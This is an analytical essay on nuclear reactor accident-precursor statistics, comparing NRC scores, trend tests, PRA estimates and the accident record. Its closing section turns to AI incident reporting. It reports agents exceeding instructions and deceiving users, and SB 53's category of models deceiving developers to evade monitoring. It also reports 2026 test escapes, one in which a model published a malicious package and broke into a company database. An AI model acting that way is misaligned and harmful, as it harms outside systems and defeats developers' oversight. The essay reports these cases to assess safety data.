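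This avoids adding up the stages because it estimates only how often events become extreme. But Sattison's tables show no score of 0.1 or more from 1984 to 1991, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve beyond the range of those years' data, as estimates of rare floods do. The model also assumes that severe accidents are larger versions of ordinary precursors, which may not be true of an earthquake that disables several systems at once.

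Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy reviewed the programme and its methods in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (1996), and identified other ways to analyse events and use the results. They found the programme useful and supported the NRC's efforts to improve it, but wanted more care in interpreting its results.

Later researchers have tried to account for differences between data sources. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) applies a hierarchical model to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident of 2010. In such a model, the prior distribution is itself uncertain, and the analyst estimates it from the data. A hierarchical model of reactors could estimate a separate failure rate for each plant while still using data from the others. This would handle differences between plants better than a single average does, but it would not supply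 missing accident sequences.

### Ranking events or estimating a frequency

The main defence of precursor scores is that they are meant for finding and ranking dangerous events, so it matters little if their sum is a poor estimate of accident frequency. The overcount arises only when the scores are added, and it does not affect the ranking. In the toy plant, each score is correct on its own, and an event in which the first system fails really is 100 times as dangerous as one in which it works.

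Errors in the scores can still distort the ranking. The industry's score for Rancho Seco, for example, would move it from third place in the 1982 report to below the threshold for a significant precursor. But an error that affects all scores about equally, such as a pessimistic diesel failure rate, changes the order much less than the total.

Sattison argues that the timing of Three Mile Island narrowed the programme's aims. People wanted to know how likely another such accident was and how close other plants had come to one, so the analysts concentrated on conditional probabilities. He thinks a good programme should also rank types of precursor by how often they occur, because frequent ones show where plants are weak, and then pass the lessons on to the people who design, run and maintain the plants. A programme can do all of this without estimating a core damage frequency.

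The NRC largely adopted this view. The 1980–1981 report was the last of the early studies to give an average frequency, which Sattison puts at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The reports for 1984, 1985 and 1986 instead showed how many precursors fell into each tenfold band of scores, and by 1994, according to Modarres, the programme no longer estimated a frequency. NRC staff continued to divide summed scores by reactor-years, but they called the result an index and used it to track changes over time. Taylor warned that its absolute size was very uncertain. In 1992 the staff were still trying to determine whether they could estimate the industry's actual risk from past precursors.

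Outside the NRC, some researchers still treat the sum as a frequency. Ayoub and colleagues describe precursor analysis as a "robust" alternative to the estimates from conventional risk models. Wheatley and colleagues used a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, supported by their precursor sum, to estimate what nuclear accidents cost society. They assumed an average of $100 billion per accident, so the expected cost was $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.

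That cost is proportional to the frequency. If the sum counts each potential accident three times and has no other errors, the correct cost is about 0.03 cents. If the models also omit sequences that make up two-thirds of the true risk, the two errors cancel and the original figure is correct.

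## What the falling number of precursors shows

The NRC no longer estimates an accident frequency from precursor scores, but it still counts precursors and tests the counts for trends. US reactors now produce about a fifth as many precursors per reactor-year as in the 1970s, and the programme has found no significant precursor since Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC considers this a sign that plants have become much safer, but warns that this conclusion should not rest on precursor data alone.

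### Counts since 1969

| Period | Precursors | Precursors per reactor-year | Significant precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 169 | 0.39 | 41 |
| 1980–1981 | 58 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 1984–1991 | 242 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 1999–2008 | 154 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2009–2018 | 138 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2015–2024 | 74 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first three totals come from the two Oak Ridge reports and from Modarres. The next two come from the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019), and Hunter gave the last in April 2025. The last two periods overlap. The rates from 1999 onwards are approximate. They are based on an assumed 100 reactors before 2019 and 95 for the final period, matching the 2025 count in NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

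The last column is a recount of the NRC's July 2024 list, which leaves out Three Mile Island. The list has 41 events from 1969 to 1979, twelve from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one from 2002. Three of the 16 events after 1979 fall in the gaps between the table's periods. There were no more significant precursors until at least September 2025, because the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for that fiscal year would include any and lists no events at power plants.

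The worst events have become rarer still. Thirteen of the 41 early events scored 0.01 or more. Only one event since then has scored that high, the 1985 loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse.

Significant precursors declined much more than precursors overall, so the total count hides most of the improvement. Between 1969–1979 and 1984–1991, the rate of all precursors fell by only about a quarter, while the rate of significant precursors fell from one every 11 reactor-years to one every 135.

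### Trend tests and the choice of years

To test for a trend, the NRC calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a trend at least as strong as the observed one if the true rate had stayed constant. It accepts a trend if p is 0.05 or less. The result depends heavily on which years the NRC includes.

| Period | All precursors | Important precursors |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–2023 | Falling (p < 0.001) | Falling (no p-value given) |
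| 1997–2016 | No trend (p = 0.39) | No trend (p = 0.08) |
| 2007–2016 | No trend (p = 0.31) | No trend (p = 0.78) |
| 1999–2018 | No trend (p = 0.08) | Falling (p = 0.002) |
| 2009–2018 | Falling (p = 0.002) | Falling (p = 0.03) |
| 2015–2024 | No trend (p = 0.6) | No trend (p = 0.6) |

The problem is clearest for important precursors, those scoring at least 1 in 10,000. All seven from 2009 to 2018 occurred between March 2010 and May 2012. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2016 Annual Report* (2017), tests in 2012 and 2013 showed a rising ten-year trend because these events came at the end of the period. By 2016 the trend had disappeared. By 2018 the same seven events were near the start of the ten years, and the test showed a falling trend.

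The lack of a trend in 2015–2024 is weak evidence that the rate was stable. At about seven precursors a year, the true rate would have to rise or fall almost threefold over the decade for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The tests therefore support only the conclusion that precursors probably did not become several times more common. Hunter goes further, concluding from the absence of rising trends that operators' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective.

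The tests also treat precursors as independent, but one cause can produce several. The blackout that hit the northeastern United States in August 2003 produced eight. Clusters like this make the p-values look like stronger evidence than they are.

Testing many groups of precursors also raises the chance of finding a false trend. Hunter tested nine groups and found one trend, a fall at boiling water reactors, with a p-value of exactly 0.05. If the nine groups were independent and nothing had changed, there would still be a 37 percent chance of at least one p-value that low. The NRC's 2018 report had found a rising trend at boiling water reactors over the previous 20 years.

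Failures of emergency diesel generators are the main exception to the decline in precursors. They produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, equalling the highest three-year total, set in 1990–1992, when more reactors were operating. The ten-year test finds no statistically significant trend (p = 0.2), but with so few events it could easily miss a recent rise like this one. The rise deserves attention because station blackout, which the generators are meant to prevent, accounts for many of the programme's highest scores.

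Part of the rise may come from counting each affected reactor separately, since the failure of one generator at Sequoyah in 2023 added two precursors, as did a similar failure at Susquehanna in 2024. In 2018 the NRC also revised a screening criterion that could lead reviewers to drop the loss of a single train, such as a failed diesel generator, too early.

### An index of risk

Counting precursors gives an event with a score of 1 in a million the same weight as one with a score of 1 in 200. The NRC therefore also publishes an ASP index, which is the sum of each year's scores divided by that year's reactor-years of operation.

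An initiating event counts once, in the year it happened. A degraded condition counts in the year of its discovery and in every earlier full year that it existed, even though its score covers at most one year. Under this rule, a fault introduced in September 2007 and found in June 2011 would count in each year from 2008 to 2011. If its score was 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the fleet had 100 reactors, it would add 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the index in each of those years. (The NRC uses nearly this example but leaves out 2008, apparently by mistake.)

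A few events make up most of the risk measured by the index. Davis-Besse accounted for about 24 percent of the total risk from the 292 precursors between 1999 and 2018. Another 38 precursors, from faults that dated back to the plants' construction, made up 26 percent. The 19 important precursors, including Davis-Besse, contributed 62 percent.

In 2015–2024, two important precursors accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Hunter describes both as losses of grid power but does not name the plants. Both must have occurred in 2019 or later, because the NRC found no important precursors between 2013 and 2018. One is probably the 2020 windstorm at Duane Arnold. Without these two events, the decade's total risk would have been about a third as large, but the number of precursors would have dropped only from 74 to 72.

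The index had no significant trend in that decade (p = 0.7). It had fallen over both the 10 and the 20 years ending in 2018, but the way it treats old faults can make it fall even when the risk is constant.

Suppose one fault is discovered each year, each has existed for ten years by then, and all have the same score. An analyst who calculates the index today will count ten faults for nine years ago, because all ten have since been discovered, but only one for the current year. The index will appear to have dropped by 90 percent, although the plants have had ten hidden faults throughout.

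Real faults vary more than this, but many last a long time. Of the 90 degraded conditions that became precursors in 2009–2018, 23 had existed for at least a decade, and nine of those dated from construction. Eight of the NRC's ten degraded conditions for fiscal year 2014 had gone uncorrected for nine years or more. The index for recent years is therefore provisional and will rise as inspectors find faults that exist now.

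It also depends on how analysts turn colour ratings into numbers. About half of the precursors in 2015–2024 came from inspection findings, which officially receive only a colour rating.

### Safer plants or fewer discoveries

Several changes in the programme affect the comparison between early and recent counts, and they do not all work in the same direction.

| Change | Effect on counts | Measured fall |
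|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in the 1970s and 1980s dropped most failures that left a backup working | Early counts too low | Too small |
| Simplified calculations, used until 1992, may have overstated some scores | Early counts too high | Too large |
| The programme widened its screening from about 2000 | Later counts higher | Too small |
| Models added earthquakes by 2018 and high winds by 2020 | Recent counts higher | Too small |
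| Operators filed fewer event reports | Recent counts may be too low | Too large |

The wider screening added many precursors to the count. Until about 2000, analysts set aside many faults that would matter only in a fire, flood, earthquake or tornado, or after a break in a high-energy pipe. From 2000 they could also include faults from inspection findings. In an October 2005 report to the NRC's commissioners, Reyes described a study that applied the older rules to the newer events, which removed 23 precursors. The programme had counted 74 in fiscal years 2001 to 2004, so the new rules may have accounted for nearly a third of them. It also counted 74 in the decade to 2024.

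Adding earthquakes seems to have mattered less, at least at first. None of the six precursors in the NRC's 2018 report had a significant contribution from earthquakes.

Fewer event reports could explain some of the recent decline in precursors. Operators filed 501 reports in fiscal year 2014, 352 in 2016, 253 in 2018 and 165 in 2024. Precursors fell much less from 2014 to 2024, from 16 to 10. If operators had stopped reporting a random two-thirds of events, precursors should also have fallen by about two-thirds. Most of the reports no longer filed were therefore probably about minor events, although inspectors also find some faults that operators do not report.

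Screening mistakes probably had little effect. In 2018 the NRC found that reviewers had wrongly dropped four reports. Analysts then examined all four and found no precursors.

The early scores are a more serious reason to doubt the trend in significant precursors, since an inflated score could put an ordinary event over the threshold. But the errors would have to be very large to explain the whole fall. If every score from 1969 to 1979 had been ten times too high, the 13 events at 0.01 or more would still be significant. That would be one every 33 reactor-years, about four times the rate in 1984–1991, even without correcting the later scores.

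The record since 2002 is also hard to attribute to chance alone. Four significant precursors occurred between 1990 and September 2025. If they had been equally likely at any time in those years, the chance of all four occurring by the end of 2002 would be about 1 in 60. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because 2002 is a natural dividing line only in hindsight.

Safer plants are therefore the best explanation for most of the long-term decline, especially among severe events. The NRC's historical chart marks several reforms that could have contributed, including changes made after Three Mile Island, a rule on station blackout, efforts to reduce reactor trips and a rule on maintenance. It is hard to tell which of them worked because the programme's methods were changing at the same time. The evidence that plants kept getting safer in the past decade is weaker, because reporting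 changed so much and the NRC's test found no trend.

### The 1990s and Davis-Besse

The number of precursors fell from 27 in 1992 to five in 1997, which was a record low at the time. The NRC's 2016 report ranks 1995, 1997, 1998 and 1999 among the seven quietest years between 1980 and 2015. Soon afterwards, the programme recorded one of its highest scores since Three Mile Island, which these totals had given no reason to expect.

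Yet some of the danger already existed. The sump and pump faults at Davis-Besse dated from its construction, and the operator originally estimated that a nozzle was leaking by 1996. These faults didn't add to the count because nobody had found them.

The programme recorded cases similar to Davis-Besse at other plants. In 1999 it recorded several weaknesses at D.C. Cook in Michigan that left equipment exposed to high-energy pipe breaks. In 2001 it recorded a design fault at Point Beach in Wisconsin that could have disabled all the auxiliary feedwater pumps. According to Reyes, half of the precursors from degraded conditions discovered in fiscal years 1997 to 2004 had begun before that period, and 45 percent had begun before fiscal year 1993. The counts for the late 1990s were low partly because the programme had not yet discovered degraded conditions that already existed.

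The number of precursors does not reliably show whether risk is rising or falling. From fiscal year 1993 to 2004, precursors scoring between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ became more common, largely because of the 2003 blackout and the wider screening, while those between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ became rarer. A rising total in those years was therefore compatible with falling risk. Similarly, the earlier total had been low even though one reactor was badly corroded.

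Over long periods, the count does give a rough idea of how many severe precursors to expect. About 5 percent of the precursors in 2009–2018 were important ones. At that rate, about four of the 74 precursors in 2015–2024 would have been important, and the actual number was two. A result that low would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. But the count doesn't help predict when or where the next important precursor will occur. In 2018, for the first time, the programme found no precursor scoring 10⁻⁵ or more, yet at least two important precursors had occurred since then by 2024.

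The details of individual events were more informative than their number. Five of the 22 precursors for fiscal year 2001 were cracks in control rod nozzles like those at Davis-Besse. However, analysts still had not finished the scores in September 2005, so the scores came too late to help.

Davis-Besse had seven of the 57 events on the NRC's list of significant precursors, more than any other plant. The first six could also have been a clue, but they all occurred between 1977 and 1985, and none involved corrosion. An analyst in 1999 might reasonably have concluded that the plant had solved its problems.

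The count of all precursors had no trend from fiscal year 2005 to 2014 (p = 0.59), but six of the seven important precursors from 2010 to 2012 involved electrical distribution systems. In 2014, partly because of that pattern, the NRC began a detailed study of electrical failures. It planned to finish in 2017, but then moved staff to other work and postponed completion to 2019.

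## Precursor estimates compared with the accidents that happened

If precursor scores are accurate and do not overlap, their sum over a long period should be close to the number of core-damage accidents in that period. The US record allows only a weak check because it contains a single accident. The worldwide record has more accidents, but it covers very different reactors, and the scores for its near misses are cruder.

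### The accident record

Since 1969 the United States has had one core-damage accident at a commercial light-water reactor (cooled by ordinary water), at Three Mile Island in 1979. Some fuel also melted in 1966 at Fermi 1 in Michigan, but that reactor was cooled by liquid sodium.

The Oak Ridge team counted 432 US reactor-years from 1969 to 1979. In 2018 Wheatley and colleagues counted 3,440 since 1980. Adding eight more years, with a fleet that had shrunk to 95 reactors by 2025 according to NEI Magazine, brings this to about 4,200. That may be slightly low, because Wheatley and colleagues also gave a total of 4,300 for all US experience, which would leave 860 reactor-years before 1980, about twice the Oak Ridge count. If the excess belongs to the later period, the total since 1980 is closer to 4,600, which would change the results below only slightly.

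In 2018, Wheatley and colleagues put worldwide operating experience at 15,000 reactor-years. More than 400 reactors have been operating since then, so the total must now be at least 18,000. Wheatley and colleagues counted five damaged cores: Three Mile Island 2, Chernobyl 4 in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The accident rate depends on which of these are counted.

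| Accidents counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, and Fukushima as one | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, plus Chernobyl | 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, plus four early or unusual reactors | 9 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The four reactors in the last row are Fermi 1, a small Swiss prototype at Lucens (1969), and two gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980). Whether they count depends on the definition of core damage. Wheatley and colleagues cite a common definition, which requires about 1 percent of a typical commercial core to melt. About 50 kilograms of uranium melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969, far less than 1 percent of a 100-ton core.

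Chernobyl clearly meets that definition, but its reactor was a Soviet graphite design that Western countries did not use, so an analyst interested only in light-water reactors could leave it out. The estimate in the first row of the table is somewhat too low because a strict calculation would also exclude the reactor-years of all other non-light-water reactors.

Fukushima should count as three meltdowns when estimating the average risk to a reactor, because three cores melted, but it is better counted as one event when estimating the statistical uncertainty, because a single tsunami caused all three. Wheatley and colleagues appear to treat all five damaged cores as independent in their 95 percent interval for the world rate, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Three independent accidents in 18,000 reactor-years give an interval of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

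### Testing the 1982 rate

In 1982, Oak Ridge added up precursor scores and estimated a core-damage rate of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The table shows how many accidents would be expected in the 4,200 reactor-years since 1980 if this or another published rate had persisted. It also shows the probability of no accidents, assuming they follow a Poisson distribution.

| Basis of rate | Rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected since 1980 | Chance of none |
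|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge 1982, upper figure | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 19 | 1 in 160 million |
| Oak Ridge 1982, lower figure | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 7 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Same events, industry's scores | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 4% |
| Average of risk assessments published by early 1983 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 | 28% |
| Oak Ridge, 1980–1981 precursors | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 | 51% |
| WASH-1400 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 81% |

The 1982 rate clearly did not persist. Even the rate implied by the industry's much lower scores for the same events would probably have produced another accident by now.

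The estimate may still have been right for the 1970s, because the plants have changed since. In 1982 the NRC expected changes it had already required to remove about 85 percent of the risk. The remaining 15 percent would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or between one and three expected accidents since 1980. The chance of no accidents would be 34 percent at the lower rate and 6 percent at the upper one. The lower end of the Oak Ridge range is therefore compatible with the later record, if the changes worked about as well as the NRC expected.

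The accident record cannot show whether the 1982 estimate was too high or plants became safer. Much of the evidence that plants became safer is the fall in severe precursors, so using that evidence to defend the estimate would be partly circular.

### The sum of the scores since 1980

The NRC lists 16 significant precursors since 1980, and their estimated core-damage probabilities add up to 0.061. If these events were the only source of risk, the chance of no core-damage accident would have been 94 percent. The twelve events from the 1980s make up 72 percent of the sum. Four events at Davis-Besse, in 1980, 1981, 1985 and 2002, account for 31 percent.

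Adding the lesser precursors requires some estimation, because no single source lists all their scores.

- **1984–1991:** Modarres's data give a total of 0.0512 for these years. The six significant precursors account for 0.024, which leaves about 0.027.
- **1992–1997:** Sattison reports how many precursors fell into each tenfold band of scores. Giving each one the geometric midpoint of its band, such as 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the band from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, produces about 0.006. The same shortcut gives 0.025 for 1984–1991, close to the figure from Modarres's data.
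- **1999–2018:** According to the NRC, Davis-Besse made up about 24 percent of the total risk from precursors in this period. With a score of 0.006 for Davis-Besse, the rest come to about 0.019.
- **2019–2024:** Hunter attributes about 65 percent of the risk in 2015–2024 to two events. Neither was a significant precursor, so each scored below 0.001, and the total for the decade was at most about 0.003.

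Together with the significant precursors, this makes a total of about 0.12, and the chance of no accident falls from 94 to about 89 percent. The total omits the lesser precursors of 1980–1983 and 1998, which would probably add only 0.01 or 0.02.

Wheatley and colleagues estimated a higher rate from the same programme's precursors. Their figure for the United States since 1980 is 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or about 0.2 accidents in 3,440 reactor-years. They do not list the scores they used, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Even at their rate, the chance of no accident in those reactor-years was about 81 percent.

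The record is therefore consistent with the scores, but it would also be consistent with very different ones. If every score were ten times too low, the expected number of accidents would be 1.2, and the chance of none would still be about 30 percent. The scores would have to be about 25 times too low for that chance to fall to 1 in 20.

Overestimates are even harder to detect. If overcounting has tripled the sum, the correct total is 0.04, and the chance of no accidents is 96 percent rather than 89 percent. No one could tell those two chances apart from a single fleet's accident record.

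### What zero accidents can rule out

If no accidents occur in T reactor-years, the 95 percent upper limit on the accident rate is about 3 ÷ T, because at that rate three accidents would be expected and there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none. For 4,200 reactor-years, the limit is 7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or about 1 in 1,400.

Current risk models give much lower figures. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) gives typical core-damage frequencies for light-water reactors of between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and cites 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a new design in Finland. The NRC likewise notes that a score of 10⁻⁴ is generally higher than the yearly core-damage probability in most US plants' own assessments.

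The upper limit is 7 to 70 times the typical values. Lowering it to 10⁻⁴ would require 30,000 reactor-years without an accident at US reactors, which a fleet of 95 would reach in about 270 years.

The limit is also somewhat optimistic because the count starts just after an accident. Starting there is reasonable, since the reforms that followed Three Mile Island changed the plants, but a period that begins after an accident and runs to the present will look safer than one with a randomly chosen start date. Including 1969–1979 gives one accident in about 4,600 reactor-years, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The 95 percent interval runs from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻³, which covers the WASH-1400 estimate, nearly all current risk assessments and every precursor estimate since 1980.

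### Worldwide accidents and the risk models

Sornette and colleagues compared PRA results with worldwide experience. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the top of the usual range, they expected about one core-damage accident in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years they considered. There were three to five, depending on whether Fukushima is counted as one accident or three.

The gap was wider for large releases of radioactivity. PRA estimates typically put these at about a tenth the frequency of core damage, which implies about 0.1 releases over the same period, but Sornette and colleagues counted two to four. They called the discrepancies worrisome but warned against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

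If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year would produce an average of 1.8 accidents in 18,000 reactor-years, with a 27 percent chance of three or more. A rate of 10⁻⁵ would produce an average of 0.18, with about a 1 in 1,200 chance of three or more. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents to explain, and the chance of at least two at the lower rate is about 1 in 70. The world's reactors have almost certainly not averaged 10⁻⁵ over their history, but an average of 10⁻⁴ is plausible. This calculation does not test the estimate for any one plant, and many of the reactors had no PRA when they started operating.

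To get more data, Sornette and colleagues turned to smaller events. They used a database that the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled from archives, newspapers and wire reports. It covers 99 events at nuclear facilities from 1952 to 2009, each of which killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The losses followed a power law:

Pr(loss ≥ S) = C ÷ S^0.7

In such a distribution, losses ten times as large occur about one-fifth as often, at any scale. PRA damage curves drop much more steeply. Sornette and colleagues found that PRA underestimated the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

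They suggested that cascades could explain the difference. In their model, an event that reaches one stage has a fixed probability of continuing to the next, and each further stage multiplies the damage. If one event in five continues and the damage grows tenfold each time, the damage follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. Event trees also describe chains of failures, but usually at one reactor at a time, so they would not include three meltdowns from a single tsunami.

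The factor of 100 is only an indirect test of core damage estimates. Sovacool's loss figures include lost production and damage to the plant, whereas WASH-1400, the source of one of the main damage curves in the comparison, was meant to estimate the risk to the public. A long shutdown can cost a great deal of money even if the reactor never came close to core damage. The database also includes facilities other than power reactors.

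They also found that the rate of events fell by about 70 percent after Chernobyl, but the distribution of losses did not change significantly. In the US precursor record, by contrast, severe events declined much more than minor ones. The two records measure different things, and a moderate change in the largest losses could easily go undetected among 99 losses spread over three periods. Still, the US data are a good reason not to assume a fixed ratio between minor and severe events, which would make a count of minor events a good guide to the risk of severe ones.

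### Near misses and accidents by region

Wheatley and colleagues proposed combining precursors from many countries to estimate the overall risk. For each region, they give a core damage frequency based on precursors and list the contribution of the major accidents separately. Subtracting that contribution and multiplying the remainder by the region's reactor-years gives the number of accidents expected from its near misses alone. This number can be compared with the accidents that happened, a check they did not make.

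| Region | Reactor-years | Accidents predicted from near misses | Actual accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, Korea and India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 1 (three cores) |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **14,900** | **3.2** | **3 (five cores)** |

The near-miss total predicted 3.2 accidents, and three happened. Some of this close agreement must be luck, because any number from one to six would have been unsurprising. Three accidents are compatible with a true expected number between about 0.6 and 9, so the check shows only that the near-miss total is unlikely to be more than about five times too high or three times too low.

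The scores outside the United States, which come from INES ratings, are also very rough, and the ratings may reflect how willing each country was to report problems. Analysts converted the ratings to scores after the accidents, so the estimates were not forecasts.

The total can also be correct even when the near misses don't reveal what will cause an accident. In Japan, Korea and India, the near misses implied about a 1 in 3 chance of at least one accident, so one accident was not surprising. But fixing the faults behind those near misses could have left Fukushima Daiichi just as exposed to a tsunami.

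### Whether old accidents describe present plants

A common objection to rates based on past accidents is that reactors have since changed. Wheatley and colleagues likewise say that their own world average does not apply to a specific site or to the present. They estimate that the US core damage frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, and attribute the drop to new equipment and lessons from the accident. In Switzerland, the Beznau plant's calculated frequency also dropped sharply after its owners spent half a billion dollars on safety systems in protected bunkers.

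Operating performance improved over the same period, with US plants producing about 60 percent of their maximum possible output in the 1980s and 80 to 90 percent after 2000. Safety systems have fewer occasions to fail when a plant runs with fewer interruptions, but a plant with high output can still have a hidden fault, as Davis-Besse did.

The reply is strong against using the 1979 accident to estimate the risk at a modern US plant, but it becomes weaker if analysts apply it after every accident. Operators and regulators usually fix the cause of an accident, so analysts will always have an argument for leaving it out, and leaving out every accident will always make the rate look close to zero. Fukushima Daiichi melted down 32 years after Three Mile Island, when risk assessment was already an established discipline.

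The lack of accidents since Fukushima does not settle whether the accident rate has fallen. More than 400 reactors operating for 15 years give at least 6,000 reactor-years. If the historical rate of three accidents in 18,000 reactor-years still held, one accident would be expected in that time, and the chance of none would be 37 percent.

For US plants, the decline in severe precursors is better evidence of improvement than the absence of accidents, because it rests on dozens of events instead of one. But it covers only the kinds of accident that the analysts' models include.

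### Precursors compared with PRA

The 1970s are the best period for comparing the two methods because their estimates differ greatly. One accident happened in the period's 432 reactor-years. Excluding Three Mile Island, the scores in the 1982 report add up to 0.94 expected accidents, or a 61 percent chance of at least one. WASH-1400's rate gives 0.02 expected accidents, or a 2 percent chance.

This comparison favours the precursor estimate, but the Oak Ridge team assigned its scores after the accident, when it was obvious that operators could fail to recover from a minor fault. INPO's total for the same near misses was about 30 times lower and would give only a 3 percent chance of an accident, so the comparison supports Oak Ridge's scores at least as much as it supports the method.

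WASH-1400 forecast accidents better than the 1982 precursor study did. Its rate implies about 0.2 US accidents from its publication in 1975 to 2026, and a 20 percent chance of at least one, so the single accident at Three Mile Island does not seriously contradict it. The 1982 rate implies at least seven accidents after 1980. But later improvements at the plants probably explain some of WASH-1400's success.

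Comparing precursor estimates with PRA results loses most of its value after the 1980s, because the NRC began scoring precursors with SPAR models, which are PRAs. Wheatley and colleagues take the similarity between recent precursor estimates and PRA results as support for US core damage frequencies below 10⁻⁴. The similarity does support part of the calculation, because if plants lost grid power or diesel generators ten times as often as in the models, the precursor total would be well above the PRA figure. But both methods use the same estimates for failures that have not happened, so an error in those estimates would affect both equally.

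The probability of those remaining failures is the least tested part of a precursor score. Apart from Three Mile Island, only two US events have scored above 0.1, the Browns Ferry fire and Rancho Seco, and neither damaged the core. That outcome is compatible with both the Oak Ridge scores and the industry's. The Oak Ridge scores of 0.39 and 0.25 imply a 46 percent chance that both reactors would avoid core damage, while the industry's scores imply that this was almost certain.

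The clearest success of precursor estimates was showing by 1982 that WASH-1400 had probably underestimated the risk. But neither precursor analysis nor PRA gave warning of Fukushima, and the accident record does not show that precursor estimates have been consistently more accurate than PRA.

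## Whether AI incident records could supply the data

The NRC's analysts have four things to work with: operators must report specified faults, the reporting rules are the same for every plant, the number of reactor-years the fleet has run is roughly known, and people outside the operating company check the scores. No AI record has all four, although AI developers now publish a good deal about how their models fail, and several failures in 2026 look much like precursors.

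### What counts as an incident

The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* calls an event an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. Most nuclear precursors would be hazards in this sense. But the OECD sets no numerical threshold like the NRC's 1 in a million, so careful readers could disagree about whether an event is a hazard.

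The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, accepts reports of harm and "near harm". Its editors rely on news reports and submissions from the public, so a near miss known only inside a company will rarely appear in it.

Another collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, gathers users' complaints about AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. It had 3,607 reports from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, which a language model had sorted by type and severity. About 41 percent involved no real damage, and 121 reports, or 3.4 percent, involved irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance. There is also no count of how often people used the agents without trouble, so if reports doubled,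 it could be because agents misbehaved twice as often or because twice as many people used them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a more selective list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of the cases, an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the list effectively disabled monitors or erased the logs. Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests, but METR left out some of the cheating it found there. The list can help show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often.

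### Who must report what

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not meet this definition. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

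California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a near miss in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential, but the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

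| Record | Who reports | Near misses | Count of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC event reports | Reactor operators, by law | Many specified faults | Reactor-years |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and the most powerful models, by law | No | Not required |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, by law | Only some deception of the developer | Not required |
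| Developers' disclosures | Developers, voluntarily | If they choose | Sometimes |

A reactor reporting rule limited to events that caused injury or serious damage would have captured few of the precursors in the NRC's record and would have excluded the corroded reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse.

### Test escapes in 2026

The best candidates for AI precursors are cases in which models under test got into real computer systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other developers to search their records. In September, it reported a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

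In all four cases, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's database.
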